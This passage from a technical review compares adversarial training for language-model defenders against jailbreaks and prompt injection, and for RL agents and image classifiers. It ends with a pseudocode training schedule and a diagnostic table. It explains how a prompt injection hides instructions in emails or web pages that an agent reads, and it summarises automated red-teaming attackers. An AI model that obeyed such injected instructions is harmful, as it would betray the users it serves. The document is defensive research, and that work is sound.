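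An adapting defender should counter this by making old successes stop working. Tava tested whether resembling an earlier success helped an attack less just after a defender update, and found that it helped about as much as before (estimated change +1.4 points, uncertainty range −2.6 to +5.3). The defender learned to prefer the refusals in its training pairs, but this did not remove the attacker's incentive to repeat itself.

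In the co-trained run, the share of attacks using the most common four-word opening rose from 7% to 16% around iteration 9 to between 83% and 88% by the end. If it was the same opening throughout, its odds grew by about a third per iteration. Attacks with this opening succeeded only 5 to 16 percentage points more often than others, and late in the run attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time.

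The explanation fits these records, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward. He also did not measure whether each update made the successful attacks more likely. In the first study, a broad attack type's share of the successes hardly predicted whether the attacker would use that type more in the next iteration.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did try a different reward in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. The agent should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task. He, Wang and colleagues first used GRPO to train an attacker with a success-only reward, against a small model that apparently stayed fixed. The attacker concentrated on two templates.

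They then trained a defender on these attacks together with a set of standard ones. The success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, which they take as evidence that narrow training attacks produce a brittle defender. But average success across unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and success for an attacker that searched for weaknesses fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Training on narrow attacks helped overall, but many attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed only 49.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%.

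Their alternative reward favours new strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and the attacker gets a higher reward when the strategies already recorded explain the new one poorly. They divided training into five phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each. With the success-only reward, attacks from an unfamiliar family succeeded in 20% of test cases against the first phase's defender and 25% against the last phase's. With the strategy reward, that rate fell from 50% to 20%. The attacks moved away from known strategies, as intended. But the defender improved more mostly because it started from a worse position, and the final difference between the two rewards was only five percentage points.

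### Why the studies disagree

The clearest agreement concerns attackers that face a frozen defender.

| Study | Defender during attacker training | Variety of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* | Frozen | One tactic in 86.3% of attacks |
| Same | Updated at every step | No tactic above 30% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Frozen | Nearly all sampled attacks use a fictional framing |
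| He, Wang and colleagues | Apparently frozen | Concentrated on two templates |
| Tava, follow-up | Frozen | ADR of 0.519 |
| Same | Updated after every second iteration | ADR of 0.552 |

Game theory predicts that attacks will become repetitive against a frozen defender, since the defender cannot adapt to them. Results conflict when both sides are trained, with attacks staying varied in Self-RedTeam but not in Tava's runs.

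Part of the difference may come from how long the attackers trained. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrote about half of its 26,000 seed prompts, producing roughly 13,000 attacks. Tava's attackers wrote 1,536 per iteration and passed 13,000 at the ninth, when the co-trained run in the follow-up was still more diverse than at the start. If Tava had stopped there, or even at iteration 12, the result would have looked much like Self-RedTeam's. The two methods learn at different speeds, so the number of attacks only roughly indicates how far each had trained. A longer Self-RedTeam run would show whether its diversity lasts.

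The defenders also adapted to very different degrees. Self-RedTeam updates the defender at every step, and attacks on it became less successful during training. An attack that stops working stops earning reward, so the attacker has to find another to keep earning it. Tava's defender received a small update after every second attacker iteration, and the old attacks kept working. If this explanation is right, an adapting defender preserves attack diversity only when it adapts enough to make the most common attacks fail.

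The measures also differ, since ADR compares attacks written for the same request, while Self-RedTeam's measure appears to compare attacks written from different seed prompts. Tava also recorded the average distance between attacks for different requests. At iteration 24, this distance was about 10% higher with the co-trained defender (0.136) than with the frozen one (0.124). That difference is closer to Self-RedTeam's 17.8% than the ADR figures are, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

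Self-RedTeam's private reasoning step is another possible cause. Self-play without it produced the least varied attacks, and Tava's attacker had no such step. Nobody has compared these explanations by varying the defender's learning rate, the length of training and the reasoning step in the same set-up.

### What a frozen attacker does to the defender

Freezing the attacker, as Ahmed did, raises a different question: how much the defender can still learn. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) froze each side in turn while training an agent to resist prompt injection. Their co-evolving attacker is a search program that uses a language model to write attacks, tries variations on them and returns to the promising ones. The search favors attacks that the agent acts on only after several normal-looking steps.

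Attack success fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds when both sides adapted. It fell much faster against a frozen attacker, from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, and then declined gradually to zero over the remaining six. When only the attacker adapted, success rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

A defender that has beaten a frozen attacker soon runs out of failures to learn from. Yang and colleagues train the defender with a variant of GRPO, so a group of responses that all earn the same safety reward contributes nothing to safety training. At an attack success rate of 4.5%, about 69% of groups of eight responses would contain no successful attack. The defender's rapid progress therefore reflects how easy the fixed attacks were to learn and is little evidence of how it would handle other attacks.

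On the same test, attacks succeeded in 9.7% of cases against the defender trained on fixed attacks and in 4.2% against the one trained against the search. The co-evolved defender also completed more of the users' tasks while under attack, 83.1% compared with 76.2%. But the frozen attacker was a standard set of openly worded injections, while the adapting one searched for disguised injections with a delayed effect, so the two defenders' training differed in the type of attack as well as in whether the attacker adapted. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) has a cleaner baseline, in which the same trained attacker stops learning while the defender continues.

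Self-RedTeam's comparison has a similar limitation. It trained one 14-billion-parameter defender on a fixed set of attacks and another by self-play, then tested both on two sets of jailbreak prompts, WildJailbreak and DAN. WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 51.4% of the time against the first defender and 27.2% against the second. DAN prompts succeeded 12.2% and 4.0% of the time. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet the success rates against its defender were 30.8% on WildJailbreak and 8.2% on DAN, still lower than with fixed attacks. At least for this model, attack diversity was not the main reason that self-play produced a stronger defender.

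A frozen collection of attacks can also work well. He, Wang and colleagues trained their final defender on a stored set of successful attacks, gathered with the strategy reward. Six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against another. They also taught the defender to check whether each action served the user's task, so the variety of the stored attacks accounts for only part of this result.

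### Does a moving attacker make training unstable?

Ahmed's warning about moving attackers has a parallel in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduces AdvGame, a method that jointly trains separate attacker and defender models. AdvGame performed best with methods related to DPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that its developers chose these methods because GRPO was unstable when both sides learned. The developers caution that better settings or rewards might make GRPO work. They obtained a strong defender by changing the learning algorithm, without freezing the attacker.

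Bullwinkel and colleagues later found that GRPO could train both sides stably. They gave each reward its own normalised advantage, started with an attacker that could already attack, and switched which side they trained every ten steps. They then removed these features one at a time, with three runs for each version.

| Version | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
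|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8% | 22.9% | 95.6% |
| Sides switch at every step | 22.9% | 28.2% | 96.3% |
| Attacker starts untrained | 32.1% | 29.4% | 96.9% |
| Rewards combined before normalising | 30.4% | 27.3% | 96.8% |

If Ahmed's explanation applied here, switching at every step should have been harmful, because it makes the attacker follow the defender more closely. The defender became somewhat weaker on one test, but it kept answering harmless prompts and training remained stable. Starting with an untrained attacker did more damage on average, though results varied widely between runs. An attacker that is too weak can cause the same problem as a frozen one. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so the defender wins early and has little to learn from.

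AdvGame's defender was more robust than theirs, with attack success rates of 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 10.3% on DAN. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the most robust defender in their main experiment.

Training against several opponents is another way to avoid depending on the latest one. The Self-RedTeam researchers report that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took this population-based approach in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, which also addressed prompt injection.

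### The defender's missing entropy

None of the experiments compared here reports the defender's policy entropy, which collapsed in Ahmed's runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tracked entropy only for the attacker. Tava measured the distance between attacks, and Yang and colleagues measured attack success and completed tasks.

The defenders' behaviour rules out the crudest kind of collapse, in which they would treat every prompt alike. In Tava's co-trained runs, the defender refused at most two more of 56 benign prompts than it had before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defenders also still treated harmful and harmless prompts differently. However, the defenders could make good decisions and still have low entropy, as could Tian and Rizoiu's propaganda detectors.

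Entropy also matters less for some of these defenders than it did for Ahmed's. Tava's defender always chooses the most likely next token when it answers, so its output is deterministic however much entropy its policy has. It learns from ready-made pairs of answers, so it doesn't need to find good responses by trying different ones. Self-RedTeam and Bullwinkel and colleagues train their defenders on sampled answers, so those defenders could stop learning early if they lose entropy. Bullwinkel and colleagues already compute the attacker's entropy over its whole vocabulary at every token. Computing the defender's entropy the same way, and reporting it separately for harmful and benign prompts, would show whether a co-evolving attacker lowers it.

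## Designing a training schedule

Nobody has measured a defender's entropy while varying only how fast the attacker changes, so there is no direct evidence on which schedule prevents the collapse that Ahmed reported. Anyone training a defender must still choose how fast the attacker changes, which old attacks to keep and how strong the attacks should be. Below, a choice is "tested" if researchers have trained defenders that way and measured the results, "inferred" if it rests on theory or on results from a different kind of task, and "untested" if it has none of this support. Researchers judged the tested choices by reward or accuracy, so even these may not preserve entropy.

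### How fast the attacker moves

Let $\theta_k$ be the defender's weights after $k$ iterations of adversarial training, and $\phi_k$ those of the source network or trained attacker. The defender's weights after ordinary training are $\theta_0$.

| Attacker | Update rule | Extra cost | Failure to expect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source | $\phi_k=\theta_0$ | One stored network | Attacks lose force, and the defender overfits to them | Tested |
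| Several frozen sources | $\phi_k$ drawn at random from M fixed networks | M networks to train | White-box attacks still succeed | Tested on images, inferred for policies |
| Refresh every N iterations | $\phi_k=\theta_{N\lfloor k/N\rfloor}$ | One stored network | The defender overshoots between refreshes | Untested with entropy control |
| Lagged average | $\phi_k=(1-\tau)\,\phi_{k-1}+\tau\,\theta_k$ | One stored network | Averaged weights may behave like no real version of the defender | Tested on one robot |
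| Alternating blocks | $N_\theta$ defender updates, then $N_\phi$ attacker updates | About twice the training steps | Oscillation, and forgetting of earlier attackers | Tested |
| Full co-evolution | $\phi_k=\theta_k$, or both sides learn from every batch | None for gradient attacks | Unstable training, or gradient masking if the attack is weak | Tested, with mixed results |

Freezing the network that supplies the gradient saves no computation in a gradient attack. In their survey, Schott and colleagues count a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so FGSM takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per observation and ten-step PGD about thirty, whether or not the network is frozen. Freezing a trained attacker does save a lot, because training it takes much more computation than its attacks, which need only one forward pass each. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation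 Robustness* explains that alternating between training the agent and the attacker doubles the number of training steps because each needs its own experience with the latest version of the other.

Another weakness of a frozen trained attacker is that, according to the survey, it may behave unpredictably when the improving defender reaches situations the attacker never saw in training. A gradient attack with a frozen source avoids this problem because it is computed anew for each observation.

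The trainer can measure how outdated a source has become by dividing the effect of its attacks by the effect of white-box attacks with the same budget. Against the robust classifier of Mądry and colleagues, attacks computed on a normally trained copy had only about 3% of the white-box effect. For a policy, the trainer can measure an attack's effect as the share of observations on which it changes the preferred action. A low ratio is a better reason to refresh the source than a fixed number of iterations, though nobody has tested this rule.

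For gradient attacks, alternating blocks and periodic refreshes are the same procedure, because the attacker has nothing to learn and only needs a new copy of the defender. Block length matters because, according to the survey, training becomes unstable if the attacker changes too much between blocks, and a defender trained too long against one attacker forgets the earlier ones. The survey also reports that researchers usually give the attacker more updates than the defender. The theory of learning speeds supports this, but Tessler and colleagues got better results by giving the defender more updates, so the ratio needs tuning for each task.

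With a lagged average, a single number, τ, sets how quickly the source follows the defender. It ranges from 0, where the source never changes, to 1, where the source is always the current defender. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) used τ = 0.1 to train the simulated robot HalfCheetah under observation attacks, which put the source nine updates behind the defender on average. The robot became more robust and still ran well without attacks, so a source that follows the defender steadily can work.

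This result is weaker evidence that the lag itself helps. The paper reports only one value of τ, and it uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which automatically adjusts the entropy bonus to keep a policy's entropy near a target. That adjustment alone may have kept the defender's entropy from collapsing.

### Sampling past opponents

The trainer can also slow the attacker down by mixing in its older versions. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of simulated robots to compete. When each robot always met the latest version of its opponent, one got ahead early and the other never recovered, which resembles the trap that Ahmed describes. Drawing a random old version of the opponent for each episode avoided this without freezing either robot, and it made training more stable and the robots more robust.

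*CompetEvo* (2024), which trains competing robots whose bodies change along with their policies, uses δ-uniform sampling. If the newest opponent is version v, the trainer draws uniformly from versions δv to v. With δ = 1 the robot always meets the newest version, and with δ = 0 it may meet any version back to the first. With δ = 0.5, the opponents are on average 50 versions behind the newest at version 200 and 250 behind at version 1,000. This gap grows during training, whereas a lagged average stays a fixed number of updates behind.

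For a gradient attack, the equivalent is to save copies of the defender and pick one as the source for each batch. The copies take little space when the network is as small as Ahmed's. For a large trained attacker, neural fictitious self-play, which the survey describes, replaces the archive with a second network. That network, $\bar\xi$, learns to imitate the actions that the attacker, ξ, has chosen over the whole of training. The defender then faces the mixture

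$$\sigma=(1-\eta)\,\bar\xi+\eta\,\xi$$

where η is the probability of using the current attacker. Because $\bar\xi$ imitates behaviour, it approximates an average of past policies.

League training keeps a pool of attackers and deliberately adds new ones. In one version, policy-space response oracles, the trainer weights the existing attackers, trains a best response to the resulting opposition, adds it to the pool and repeats. This covers more kinds of attack than keeping past versions of a single attacker, but every addition requires a full training run. The experiments with adversary populations on robots support using several attackers, but they do not show whether sampling past versions preserves the defender's entropy.

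### Replaying old attacks

A defender that meets new attacks may also forget how to resist old ones. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) trained image classifiers on five attacks, one after another. A network with no protection against forgetting ended with 58.1% accuracy under the last attack and between 46.5% and 50.4% under the earlier four. Their best method scored between 67.4% and 69.8% under all five, which suggests that the attacks are about equally hard for a network that forgets little. Forgetting therefore probably explains most of the first network's gap, though differences in difficulty may contribute.

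One study compared two ways to reduce forgetting when a network is trained on five attacks in sequence. The first stores old attacked images and trains the new network to agree with its predecessor. It averaged 58.3% accuracy over the five attacks, compared with 50.6% for a network with no protection against forgetting. The second, which the study proposes, averaged 68.6%. It leaves a pretrained network unchanged and adds small trainable modules, with a separate router for each attack type that selects which modules process an image. Old routers stay fixed when a new attack is added. Another network predicts which router suits each image. To train that network, the method stores only the mean and covariance of the features from each earlier stage.

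In these tests, separating the defences helped more than replay did. Adding the network that chooses between routers raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 65.5%, and resampling old features raised it by another three points. But the method that stored old images retrained about 83 million parameters, while the routing method trained 58,000 on top of a frozen network, so the frozen network may account for some of the advantage.

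The order of attacks may matter too. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite found that networks forget more when training goes from hard attacks to easy ones. That is another reason to raise the attack budget over time.

None of these networks was a policy, and the attacks changed type according to a fixed list instead of reacting to the defender. It is therefore an inference that replay would help Ahmed's agents. Replay would also need care with PPO, which learns from fresh experience, because old observations come with actions and advantages from an outdated policy. Two untested options are to store the old source networks and use them to attack new observations, or to use old attacked observations only in the consistency penalty, which needs no advantages.

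### Ramping the strength

An agent learns little from attacks that are too weak, and attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible. Ahmed introduces his consistency penalty after a delay, then gradually increases its weight. The trainer can also gradually increase the attack budget or the share of attacked inputs. The survey recommends starting with few attacks so that the agent learns the task first.

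Increasing the adversary's strength on a fixed timetable may not be enough. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, by Reddi and colleagues, compares several schedules on 15 simulated control tasks in which an adversary pushes the agent with strong forces. One applies no force for the first fifth of training, then increases it linearly to full force, which it holds for the last fifth. Another raises the limit on the force only while the agent performs above a threshold. A third makes the adversary less random as training goes on.

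The table shows the average change in reward compared with ordinary SAC training. The first figure appears to come from tests against a new adversary trained to beat the finished agent. The second comes from tests without an adversary but with altered properties such as mass and friction.

| Training schedule | Against a new adversary | Under altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full force throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
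| Linear ramp of force | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adaptive ramp of force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Adaptive reduction of the adversary's randomness | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Neither schedule that ramped up the attacker's force did better against a new adversary than training at full force from the start. The linear ramp is harder to compare with the others because it used a different kind of attacker, which searched by gradient descent and interfered with the agent's own actions. The two adaptive schedules are more alike, and the one that controlled the attacker's randomness worked much better than the one that controlled its force.

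### Making the attacker less random

The winning schedule, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), applies entropy regularization to both players, with a separate bonus weight for each. The adversary's weight, the temperature α, sets how random the adversary is. At the solution, the adversary chooses action a in situation s with probability

$$\nu(a\mid s)\;\propto\; e^{-J(s,a)/\alpha}$$

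where J(s,a) is the reward the agent can still expect after that action. Suppose the adversary can push in two directions, and one costs the agent one more unit of reward than the other. At α = 10 the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time, at α = 1 it does so 73% of the time, and at α = 0.1 almost always. The agent thus begins against something close to random noise and ends against a nearly optimal opponent.

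QARL draws α from a probability distribution $p_\omega$ and shifts this distribution toward zero when the agent can cope:

$$\min_{\omega}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\text{target}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim p_\omega}[J]\ge\xi,\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}\big)\le 0.5$$

The first constraint requires the agent's expected reward, J, to stay above a threshold ξ. When the reward falls below ξ, the temperature stays the same or rises again. The second constraint limits how far the distribution can move in one update. In the experiments, the distribution's mean starts at 0.05 and can fall to 0.001.

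Reddi and colleagues also varied the limit of 0.5 on three tasks. With a much lower limit, the adversary was still too random at the end of training. With a much higher one, its behaviour changed too abruptly for the agent to adapt, and the schedule stalled. This failure is some of the best direct evidence that an attacker can change too fast for a defender, and it supports the general idea behind Ahmed's explanation. The experiment also shows that an intermediate speed works better than a very slow one.

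In a maze where the adversary blew wind at a four-legged robot, ordinary adversarial training settled on a poor policy, while QARL's robot learned to anchor itself with one leg and reached the goal even in wind four times as strong as in training. Both robots trained with SAC, which pushes the agent's entropy toward a fixed target. If SAC kept entropy near that target, the first robot got stuck without an entropy collapse, so a fixed-strength adversary can probably trap a defender in a bad policy in a way that an entropy floor would not catch. Reddi and colleagues report no entropies, so this is an inference.

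A gradient attack has no policy whose randomness could change, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes a similar control for attacks on observations. Its attacker chooses a false observation that lowers the agent's expected reward, and is penalized for departing from a uniform choice among all permitted observations. Lowering the penalty moves the attack from random noise toward the worst permitted attack. The attacker needs no training of its own, because for a fixed agent its expected reward is the negative of the agent's, so the network that estimates the agent's reward can also rate the candidate observations. Nobody has yet combined this attacker with a QARL-style schedule.

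### Reward-preserving attacks

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues set the strength of each attack according to the situation. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge, where a distortion that would be harmless in an open field can make the task impossible. An attack preserves a share ρ of the reward if, for a policy adapted to that attack,

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\rho\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

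$Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the best achievable reward without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable reward under the most harmful permitted attack. If $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is 100, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is 20 and ρ is 0.6, the attack must leave a reward of 68 achievable.

The method cannot compute the exact values for a neural policy, so it estimates them for the lagged copy of the defender. A network predicts the copy's reward at 40 attack sizes, and the trainer finds the largest size that satisfies the inequality. It then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution, scaled so that 1% of attacks exceed this limit. The average attack is about a fifth of the limit.

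On HalfCheetah, values of ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained with a fixed attack size resisted attacks of that size but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the size at random gave broader robustness, and training with reward-preserving attacks led to still higher reward, whether or not the agent was attacked during testing. With two other ways of choosing the attack's direction, agents trained on one size sometimes did slightly better at that size. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting.

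Random attack sizes take little extra computation and have had some testing, so they could replace the single budget in Ahmed's training. The full reward-preserving method fits his training less well, because his training attacks never reduce the agents' reward. As a rough substitute, the worked schedule holds the budget steady whenever clean success falls.

### A worked schedule

The following schedule is for a five-action policy like Ahmed's. It takes the 30% share of attacked inputs, the maximum budget of 0.15 and the two limits on the entropy bonus from his work. The other thresholds are starting points without experimental backing, and nobody has tested the schedule as a whole.

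```
# Phase 1: clean pre-training
train the defender with PPO on clean observations until success levels off
baseline <- copy of the defender
sources  <- [baseline]
probe    <- 1,000 observations recorded from the baseline
H0, A0   <- entropy of the baseline on the probe set, clean and attacked
S0       <- clean success of the baseline
bonus    <- 0.01
eps_top  <- 0
save the defender

# Phase 2: adversarial training
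for k = 1, 2, ..., K:
    collect experience on clean observations
    for each minibatch:
        source <- random member of sources
        eps    <- random number between 0 and eps_top
        attack 30% of the observations with PGD, using source and eps
        update the defender with PPO, consistency penalties and bonus

    H, A <- entropy of the defender on the probe set, clean and attacked
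    S    <- clean success of the defender
    low  <- (H < H0 / 2) or (A < A0 / 2)

    # entropy floor
    if low:  bonus <- min(0.05, 1.5 * bonus)
    else:    bonus <- max(0.01, bonus / 1.5)

    # attack strength
    if S > S0 - 5 points:  eps_top <- min(0.15, eps_top + 0.005)

    # rescue
    if low and S < S0 - 10 points:
        restore the last saved defender
        eps_top <- eps_top / 2
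    else if not low:
        save the defender

    # refresh, paused while entropy is low
    if k is a multiple of 20 and not low:
        add a copy of the defender to sources
        keep only the baseline and the four newest copies

# Phase 3: final test
pick the saved defender with the best success under white-box attacks
freeze it
train three new attackers against it, each from a different random seed
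report its lowest success under these attackers, FGSM and PGD
```

The attack source stays frozen for the first 20 iterations. The pool then grows to five networks, so the newest copy supplies only about a fifth of the attacks and the original baseline stays in the pool. If the entropy floor is too high for the task, the source is never refreshed and stays frozen for the whole run, which Ahmed has shown can work.

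The floor is half the baseline's entropy rather than a fixed value such as 0.2 nats, because an agent that solves the task can also have entropy that low. Entropy is measured on the same 1,000 observations each time because it would otherwise fall when an agent learned to reach easier situations, even if how it decides had not changed.

The schedule can't rely on the entropy bonus alone, because raising it much can make the best move far less likely. In the earlier example, where one move is worth 0.05 more than the other four, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the best move's probability from 97% to 40%. The schedule also restores an earlier defender when both entropy and success have fallen. Pan's weight resets in image classifiers give this step some indirect support. Each measurement of success needs at least 120 agents, as in Ahmed's tests, because with fewer a ten-point drop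 could easily be chance.

In the final test, each new attacker is a policy that sees an agent's true observation and chooses how to distort it within the budget. It earns reward when the defender fails. The trainer should run this test only after picking the defender, because choosing the defender by its score against these attackers would make them part of training. Reddi and colleagues used the same kind of test for every method they compared.

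### What to log

Policy entropy on clean inputs and on attacked inputs should be separate records, but neither reveals whether a policy still uses its observations. For that, the trainer can average the action probabilities over the n probe observations and take the entropy of the result:

$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a\mid o_i),\qquad I=H(\bar\pi)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_i)\big)$$

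The difference I is the mutual information between observation and action. It is zero when the policy acts the same way whatever it sees. The table covers the case where each of the five moves is correct equally often.

| Policy | Average entropy | Entropy of the average | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the right move 97.4% of the time | 0.16 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| Goes up 97.4% of the time, whatever it sees | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
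| Picks at random | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

The first two policies have the same entropy, but one has solved the task and the other is degenerate, so Ahmed's figure of 0.2 nats isn't enough to distinguish them.

Tracking success under attack also requires several measurements. Using a one-step white-box attack (FGSM) together with a multi-step one (PGD) can expose gradient masking, and both are fast enough to run every few iterations. A fresh attacker can expose weaknesses that both miss, but training one takes a full run, so it makes sense only at the end and perhaps once or twice before. Two further measurements take almost no extra compute: how often the frozen sources change the defender's preferred move compared with a white-box attack, and how many preferred moves on the clean probe set have changed since the last refresh.

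If the attacker is itself a policy or a language model, its entropy and the diversity of its attacks need records of their own.

### From symptoms to adjustments

The status in the last column applies to the adjustment, not the diagnosis. Repeating the run with the same random seeds and the refresh switched off makes most of these diagnoses more reliable.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Adjustment | Status |
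|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls while success under attack rises | The policy is solving the task | None; lower the floor if it keeps pausing the refresh | Inferred |
| Entropy falls, success stalls, I stays high | Overconfidence from too many gradient steps per batch or a weak bonus | Take fewer steps per batch, then raise the bonus | Tested on language models |
| I falls toward zero | The policy is ignoring its observations | Lower the penalty weights and the attack budget | Inferred |
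| Entropy falls after each refresh but not in the frozen run | The moving source | Refresh less often and draw more attacks from old copies | Untested |
| Preferred moves flip back and forth between refreshes | The defender is chasing the latest source | Keep more old copies in the pool | Tested on competing robots, for stability only |
| Frozen sources rarely change a move, but white-box attacks often do | The sources are out of date | Refresh them, or add independently trained networks | Inferred from image classifiers |
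| Success rises under FGSM and falls under PGD | Gradient masking | Train with multi-step attacks and restore an earlier defender | Tested on image classifiers |
| Success falls under attacks that the defender used to resist | Forgetting | Replay old attacks or bring back old sources | Tested on image classifiers |
| Clean success falls as the budget rises | The attacks are too strong | Hold or lower the budget until success recovers | Tested on robots, with mixed results |
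| Every record looks good, but a fresh attacker wins | The training attacks were too narrow | Add that attacker to the pool and test with another new one | Inferred |
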